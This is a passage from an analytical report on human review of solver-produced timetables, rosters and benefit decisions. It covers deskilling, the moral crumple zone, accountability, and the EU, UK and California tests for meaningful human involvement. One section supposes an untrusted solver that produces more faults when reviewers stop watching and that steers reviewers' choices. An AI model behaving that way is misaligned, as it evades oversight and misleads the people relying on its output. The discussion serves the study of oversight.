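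In reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend regular practice without the software and separate audits of performance with and without it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, similarly calls for reviewers to show that they can overrule a system.

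Officials who review timetables could practise by repairing one by hand, or by choosing from a set of past timetables without seeing which one the solver ranked highest. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, but this practice takes little effort and also keeps the fallback usable if the solver is unavailable.

### When to drop the review or take back the decision

A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. If H is the harm from a residual fault, c the cost of a review and L the loss from rejecting a sound proposal, this means

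p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·L.

In a hypothetical example, 5% of nursing rosters have a residual fault, and each fault wastes 40 hours of hospital staff time. A review takes half an hour, and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound rosters, which wastes five hours each time. The review saves time overall if reviewers catch more than about 30% of the faults. If they catch 80%, it saves about one hour per roster.

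An untrusted solver may produce few faulty rosters while people review its work and more when they stop, so p may depend on the review. A hospital whose reviewers catch only 20% may therefore still have reason to keep the review.

Designers can therefore safely drop the human step only if even the worst option that passes the formal checks would be acceptable, because the solver might choose it. Assigning lessons to equivalent classrooms might qualify, once a program has confirmed that every class has enough seats. Setting school hours does not qualify, because a lawful timetable could still open all ten schools at 8:40.

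Software now does some narrow medical tasks without human review. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which software screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading each image. It detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease. That trial could directly measure whether the software achieved its purpose, but no test can do this for the parts of a timetable left to human judgment.

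When the remainder matters and the review does not work, people should take the decision back from the solver. They can draw up the timetable themselves or choose from random draws, and still run the formal check on the result. The conditions for doing so include any of these:

- Reviewers still miss too many seeded faults after changes to their questions, workload and information.
- The estimated share of proposals with a residual fault rises above a limit set in advance.
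- Records suggest that the solver is steering the choice, and the remedies have not stopped it.
- Nobody on the staff can judge a timetable without the solver's help.

Someone with access to the records of many decisions should apply these conditions, because individual reviewers see too few cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases. As Sánchez notes, clinicians could not detect this because they saw the program's alerts one patient at a time.

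## Who is blamed when a passing decision turns out wrong

Even a good review misses some faults. When one of them causes harm, the records show that the decision passed the formal checks and that an official approved it, so people may blame the official rather than the checks. That is sometimes fair, but not if the official had no way to find the fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense. This can happen by accident or by design.

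Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running.

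Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, when the remedy was to push the nose down. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points to other causes:

- The controls gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing.
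- The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm.
- Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and that automation has made flying much safer. Her claim is about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She also doesn't think that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones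 are most likely to form right after a well-publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Why a pass points to the reviewer

Elish's discussion of certification applies most directly to the design studied here. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and no certificate covers how the two work together. By those rules, the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, so only the pilots could have failed.

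A formal check can have the same effect. If the check is correct, a timetable that passes breaks no hard constraint, so any fault must lie in the part the design assigns to the reviewer. It then seems to follow that she should have caught the fault, whatever she knew at the time.

But other people also shaped the decision by choosing which considerations to leave to her, supplying the data, and picking the options she saw. The check may also be faulty, in which case the records will show that a timetable passed even though it breaks a rule.

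A scope statement can make the problem worse. A line such as "The program did not check after-school care" helps the reviewer decide where to look, but after a failure it also looks like proof that the district warned her. If she had no time to ask about after-school care, the warning gave her no more control and made her easier to blame.

The pilots had less than four and a half minutes, but a district can give the official weeks. It can also decide in advance what she will know and what she may refuse.

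### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the last seconds before the crash from the US accident investigators' report.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
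|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian, then misclassifies her for 4.1 seconds |
| 1.5 | The software first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The car begins a controlled slowdown and warns the driver for the first time |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

The driver could brake or steer at any time, but she could not change how the software drove or see that it was failing to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's setup also switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which, according to Elish, would probably have stopped the car before it hit the pedestrian. To stop the car, the driver had to notice the danger herself by watching the road, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to intervene.

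The driver was partly to blame. Police said she had been streaming a television show, and a driver watching the road might have braked in time. But Chiodo and colleagues also find failures in the software, the workflow, the interface and the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged only the driver, who had the least say over how the system worked. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

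### Doctors who signed denials in batches

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx picked out treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis under Cigna's rules, and doctors signed the denials in batches. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each.

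According to ProPublica, the doctors could sign without opening the patient's file, so they may have seen little beyond the software's result. A doctor could presumably open a file and remove a claim from the batch, but that would take longer than 1.2 seconds. It is not publicly clear whether doctors could refuse to work this way without consequences for their jobs.

In their summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), patients suing Cigna accuse its doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna argues that a similar suit in Connecticut relies on a "misleading" news article, according to Law360's case page, *Snyder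 et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023).

The California case is still far from a verdict. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of it proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that he found three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, shows that the two sides had yet to file their arguments on whether the case can cover a wider class of patients. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

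The patients are suing Cigna, not the doctors, so in this case the people closest to the decisions have not taken the blame. They argue that California law required Cigna to examine claims individually. If the allegations are true, the doctors' signatures made it look as though a doctor had done so. A person with little control over a system can therefore provide legal cover for it as well as absorb the blame.

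### Oversight that excuses a weak system

Green (2021) finds a similar problem in public policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to use and shift responsibility from the leaders and vendors who chose and built a system to the staff who operate it.

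According to Green, this lets an agency promote an algorithm while deflecting criticism of it. Austria's employment service promotes its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but responds to criticism by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff must review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said the technology had not failed, although he had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate.

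Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. He also rejects frequent overrides as a safeguard, because he thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs constant correction.

Part of Green's argument does not apply to this design. He mostly considers people who second-guess predictions, such as the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and algorithms often predict such things better than people do. The reviewer of a timetable judges matters that the formal check doesn't cover. Green would also have agencies build every relevant consideration into the algorithm, which is impossible for considerations that nobody can formalise.

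His criticism of leaders still applies. A district could defend a careless set of constraints by saying that an official approves every timetable. To make that defence honestly, the district would need evidence that the official catches faults the formal checks miss, for example from tests with deliberately planted faults.

### How much the reviewer can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify systems by how a person's answers enter the computation. They treat the person as an *oracle*, an outside source that a program consults at certain steps. A question to the person is a *real query* only if the answer can change which outputs are possible. The power to stop the program does not count. This gives three classes, each corresponding to a concept from computability theory.

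| Class | Formal counterpart | Planning a car journey | Choosing a school timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Total function: the output does not depend on the person | Accept or ignore a single route | Approve or reject a single timetable |
| Endpoint action | Many-one reduction: the program asks one real query, and the answer is the output | Choose one of several routes | Choose from an option set |
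| Involved interaction | Turing reduction: the program can ask any number of real queries | Answer questions about dates, luggage and passengers as the plan develops | Request changes and have the solver search again |

The design studied here can belong to any of the three, depending on what the district allows. If the reviewer gets a set of options, it is an endpoint action. If the reviewer can also keep requesting new timetables, it becomes an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person who mechanically passes on the machine's output is only monitoring, even if the design offers more, and this applies to a reviewer who always takes the first timetable.

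The classes set only an upper limit on the reviewer's control, and the reviewer may have much less. For example, asking a reviewer to choose among five nearly identical timetables still counts as a real query because the answer changes the output, even though the choice hardly matters.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the class also affects how easy it is to assign responsibility. In trivial monitoring and endpoint action, the person makes one clear decision at the end, so her contribution is easy to identify, but she may know little about how the machine arrived at the options. In an involved interaction, she sees and influences more of the process, but each answer affects the next question, so it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it.

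An easy attribution can still be wrong. The Uber driver's job was trivial monitoring, and her contribution was easy to identify partly because the design gave her so little to do. The trade-off may also be milder for timetables than the paper suggests. Suppose the reviewer asks to keep Lawton at 9:30, and the next timetable opens Ortega preschool at 7:50. The district can rerun the search without her request and see whether the preschool's time changes back. This test is less conclusive if the solver gives different answers to the same input.

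### The case for a named person

One good reason to make a named person answer for each decision is that they may take more care. Another is that anyone harmed by the decision knows whom to hold to account. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as people can.

Some evidence supports the first reason. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people doing a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants had the information they needed to do better, but a reviewer may not have it.

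A constructed example shows why this matters. Suppose that 4% of nursing rosters have a residual fault, and that an extra half-hour of review cuts the share of faults a reviewer misses from 60% to 20%. The extra care then prevents a missed fault in 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6% of reviews. If missing a fault costs the reviewer as much as P hours of work, taking care is worth her while when

0.016 × P > 0.5,

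or when P is more than about 31 hours. Now suppose she cannot reach the ward managers, so the extra half-hour only cuts the share she misses to 55%. The penalty would have to exceed 250 hours to have the same effect. If extra care made no difference, no penalty would make her more careful.

A heavy penalty for passing a bad roster can also make the reviewer reject sound ones, since nobody blames her for rejecting them. And if she takes all the blame, the people who write the constraints and set her deadlines have less reason to improve them.

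The second reason is that victims need someone to hold to account, but that does not have to be the reviewer. A single official can rarely pay compensation or change the system. In Tempe, Uber settled with members of the victim's family.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest British asbestos cases as a model for when nobody can trace the cause of a failure. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. The courts ruled that every employer that had materially increased the risk was liable. An employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure could owe 30% of the damages. A 2006 law then let workers recover the full amount from one employer, which could seek contributions from the others. A school district could follow the same principle by answering to families for the whole decision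 and working out afterwards who should have prevented the failure.

### Assigning responsibility before use

The district can settle most of these questions before the first search by naming, for each type of failure, one person who will have the information to notice the problem, the time to act on it and the power to prevent it. The table is a hypothetical example for a school district.

| Failure | Source of information | Time to act | Power needed | Who answers for it |
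|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong constraint | The people who stated the rule, and test cases | Before the search | Change or reject the constraint | The official who approves the constraints |
| Faulty check | Independent tests of the program | Before first use and after every change | Stop the district from using the program | The head of the software team |
| Bad data | The district register and the schools | Before each search | Correct the data or delay the search | The keeper of the register |
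| Omitted option | The options that the reviewer will not see | Before the review | Add an option or order a new search | The person who assembles the option set |
| Poor judgment | The scope statement, and people who can answer questions about it | During the review | Reject every option and use an acceptable fallback | The reviewer |

Each person confirms in writing that they have what their row requires, and may refuse the role if they do not. If nobody meets all three of a row's requirements, the district should change the design before using it. If the district goes ahead anyway, the superintendent who approved the design is accountable for the gap. The solver has no row because it cannot be held accountable, though the district may have a claim against the solver's vendor.

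The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral shows what can happen when the person on duty lacks what the role requires. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm system reported a fire but not its exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. A guard searched the attic of the wrong building, and the employee called his manager instead of the fire brigade. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade.

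As an example of how the table works, suppose the district adopts the compromise timetable with 2,406 pupils in its fullest slot. On the first morning, nobody is there to open Ortega preschool at 7:50, and small children wait outside. The district goes through the rows in order. No constraint was wrong, because the district had no reliable staffing data and had deliberately left staffing to people. The program tested every constraint correctly, and the register was accurate. The scope statement included a note that nobody had confirmed the staffing at Ortega. That leaves the last two rows, and who is blamed depends on how the district ran the review.

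In one version, the official had two weeks and the phone number of the preschool's head. One of her options was a timetable with no preschool opening at 7:50, and she could also have rejected every option and used a lawful fallback. She approved the compromise without calling. She had the information, time and power to prevent the failure, so she is responsible for it.

In another version, the official received the options on a Friday evening and had to decide by Monday morning, while the preschool was closed. Every option opened Ortega at 7:50, and the only fallback was the current hours, which fail the check. The person who assembled the options is responsible for the missing alternative, and the superintendent is responsible for the deadline and the unusable fallback. The official could still have written that she was unable to judge the staffing, and she is responsible only for not doing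 so.

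## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

The lawfulness of a decision can also depend on whether an official had a real chance to judge it. Several laws impose extra duties when no person took a meaningful part in a decision, and some set out what counts as meaningful.

Most of these laws concern decisions about individuals. A timetable that sets hours for ten schools probably falls outside them because it does not assess any particular person. A roster that assigns shifts to named nurses comes closer, and a decision about someone's benefits is a clear case.

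### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The article does not specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

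The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered more than the final human step in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her broadly how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

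The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, for three reasons:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning and can include a calculated score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing of personal data.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because lenders drew strongly on such scores and a poor one led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be treated as a preparatory step and the safeguards would not cover it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't because it did not have the information.

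The ruling depends on how lenders use the scores in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the description of that use given by the German court that referred the case. According to Michalsons, the German court then had to decide whether national law authorised this kind of scoring.

### Could an option set be a decision?

The SCHUFA judgment concerns a score, not a set of options from which a person picks. One argument for extending it to option sets is that they can limit the outcome more than a score does, because a lender can ignore a poor score but a reviewer cannot choose an option that the solver left out. Another is that the gap in protection could reappear when a vendor runs the solver and a public office picks from its output. The vendor can describe the option set as preparation, while the office may be unable to explain why other options are missing.

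There are also good arguments against it. A poor score pointed only to refusal, whereas a set of different options leaves the result open. The Court relied partly on the involvement of three parties, but an office that runs its own solver has more of the information the affected person would need. SCHUFA's score evaluated a person, while some solvers only combine permitted elements into a plan. Finally, a very broad reading would turn ordinary shortlists and search results into decisions that Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

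The case for extending the SCHUFA judgment is strongest when all the options share the feature that harms the person, because the solver has then settled that feature whichever option the reviewer picks. The case is weaker when the options differ on what matters to the person and the reviewer can ask for others. When the solver offers only one option and reviewers almost always approve it, the situation is already close to the facts in SCHUFA.

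If a court treated the option set as the decision, a public office would usually need a law that authorises such a decision and provides safeguards. The affected person could also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the set.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR asks whether a decision was automated, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. In the version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

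- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The Act places most of these duties on the provider, who builds the measures into the system or specifies measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2) as requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two such people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

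In the design studied here, a scope statement would help with the first and third items, and the right to reject every option would help with the fourth. But that right is worth little without an acceptable fallback, which Article 14 does not require.

Article 14's mention of automation bias is relevant to this design because it refers particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. But the article only requires that people can remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the office using the system decides how many cases each official has to review.

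These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

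### The UK's statutory test and draft guidance

The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

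Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about each decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as the health records involved in many benefits claims.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Someone who is meaningfully involved should:

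- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Meaningful human involvement has to happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The ICO also says that designing or building the system doesn't count. By that standard, an official who wrote the hard constraints months ago has not taken part in today's decision. But the ICO says in its draft that a system is not making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. The formal check may or may not be making a decision of its own, depending on how simple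 its rules are and whether they evaluate the person.

Another example in the draft supports treating the selection of options as a decision. The ICO says a video service makes a solely automated decision, though usually not a significant one, when it uses someone's viewing history to choose what to recommend. By the same reasoning, a solver that uses a claimant's data to pick three benefit packages may be making a decision, even if an official makes the final choice. The parallel is imperfect because the official, unlike the viewer, is choosing for someone else.

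An automated decision is still automated even if the person affected can appeal it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes *human involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from *human intervention*, a review that the person can request afterwards.

An official's signature may not be enough either. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports the regulator's view that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. An override rate cannot show this, so an office needs other evidence, such as whether reviewers catch faults deliberately seeded in the output.

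Organisations have a reason to describe their systems as human-led, and the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many classify theirs as "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. It also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% said the checking was significant. The organisations described their own practices, so these answers do not show how many of the checks would meet the draft's criteria.

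The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Edwin Coe, another law firm, expects the final guidance later this year (*AI and recruitment*).

The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A process with an approval button would therefore not count as entirely automated, even if nobody had time to read the case.

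### California's definition

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of "substantially replace", which is to use a technology's output "to make a decision without human involvement". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists what human involvement requires. The reviewer must:

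1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review the output and other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision

An earlier draft of California's rules was closer to the SCHUFA judgment. In it, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed to cover technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, which would probably have included many option sets. The agency later dropped the phrase to simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere, but it says it may revisit the definition.

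The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for its use. Significant decisions include some about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Assigning work to employees can count, so the rules might cover a private hospital's roster. They don't cover school districts or public benefits offices, because these are not businesses under the rules.

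### What the tests have in common

The table compares what three of the tests require of the reviewer.

| Element | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can disregard or override the output | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| Information | Understands the system's limits and output | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Reviews the output and other relevant information |
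| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Trained to understand the system and its risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Influence on the result | Must be possible | Review must have an actual impact | Must be possible |

Article 22 lists none of these elements. In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered only how strongly the machine's output influenced the result in practice.

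Time is the least developed element of these tests. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim would be hard to defend under any of them, but none establishes whether two minutes would be enough.

### A benefits office under each test

In this hypothetical example, a public office pays housing support. A solver combines payments and conditions into packages for each claimant. The formal check confirms that the claimant is eligible for every part of a package, and an officer then picks one of the packages.

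One claimant cares for her father every morning. Four packages pass the check, but the solver shows the officer only the first three.

| Package | Monthly payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | €420 | Job training, three mornings a week |
| B | €450 | Job training, five mornings a week |
| C | €390 | Job training, two mornings a week |
| D (not shown) | €400 | None |

The officer knows how the system works and spends ten minutes on the claimant's file. She can't edit a package, but she can reject all three, which would delay the first payment by six weeks. She picks C because it requires the least training. The claimant then has to pay someone to look after her father two mornings a week, although package D would have paid her more and required no training.

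The next table applies each test as if it covered the office. No court has ruled on these facts, so the results are judgments about how the tests would probably apply.

| Test | Enough human involvement? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of Article 22 | Probably | The officer chose between packages that really differed |
| SCHUFA, extended to option sets | Probably not | The solver had already settled that the claimant would have to train |
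| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably | The officer understood the system and could reject its output |
| UK draft guidance | Doubtful | She influenced the outcome but could not alter a package |
| California | Probably | She reviewed the file and had the authority to choose |

The benefits officer's involvement may or may not count as meaningful under UK law. The ICO accepts that a manager makes a human decision when she reviews attendance data from an automated system before warning an employee. The officer similarly read the file and made a choice. But the manager can decide not to give a warning, while the officer could avoid the training condition only by making the claimant wait six weeks.

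What the office should do next also depends on which test applies. Under the extended SCHUFA reasoning, it would need legal authority for the solver's selection and would have to be able to explain that selection. Under the UK rules, it would have to provide the safeguards, and meet the stricter conditions if the solver used health data. Under Article 14, the focus would instead be on how the vendor and the office had set up the officer's job.

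If every package fails the check, the officer never sees the case, and the claimant is refused without any person taking part in the decision. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, so Article 22 probably applies here too. In the UK, the office might argue that it was only applying a rule that people had set, like the business that accepts certain cards. But the ICO treats an automatic assessment of benefit entitlement as solely automated when it relies on profiling. The office can avoid the dispute by having an officer review every such case before the refusal takes effect.

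### Who chose the options

None of these tests depends on who chose the options in front of the reviewer, how many options passed the check, what the missing ones had in common, or whether the fallback was acceptable. In the benefits example, the officer could fully meet California's definition without learning that package D existed.

Rules on hiring software come closest to dealing with omissions. Edwin Coe describes CV screening and candidate-ranking tools as a textbook example of automated decision-making. When such a tool removes a candidate, it is easy to see who lost out and that nobody reviewed their application. But a claimant still gets a decision from an officer when a solver removes package D, and has no obvious reason to suspect that anything is missing.

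The UK draft tells organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. An office could also record how many options passed the checks, the rule used to choose which ones to show, and a sample of those not shown. With a right to request missing options, the officer in the example could have asked for a package with no morning commitments and found package D without delaying the payment.
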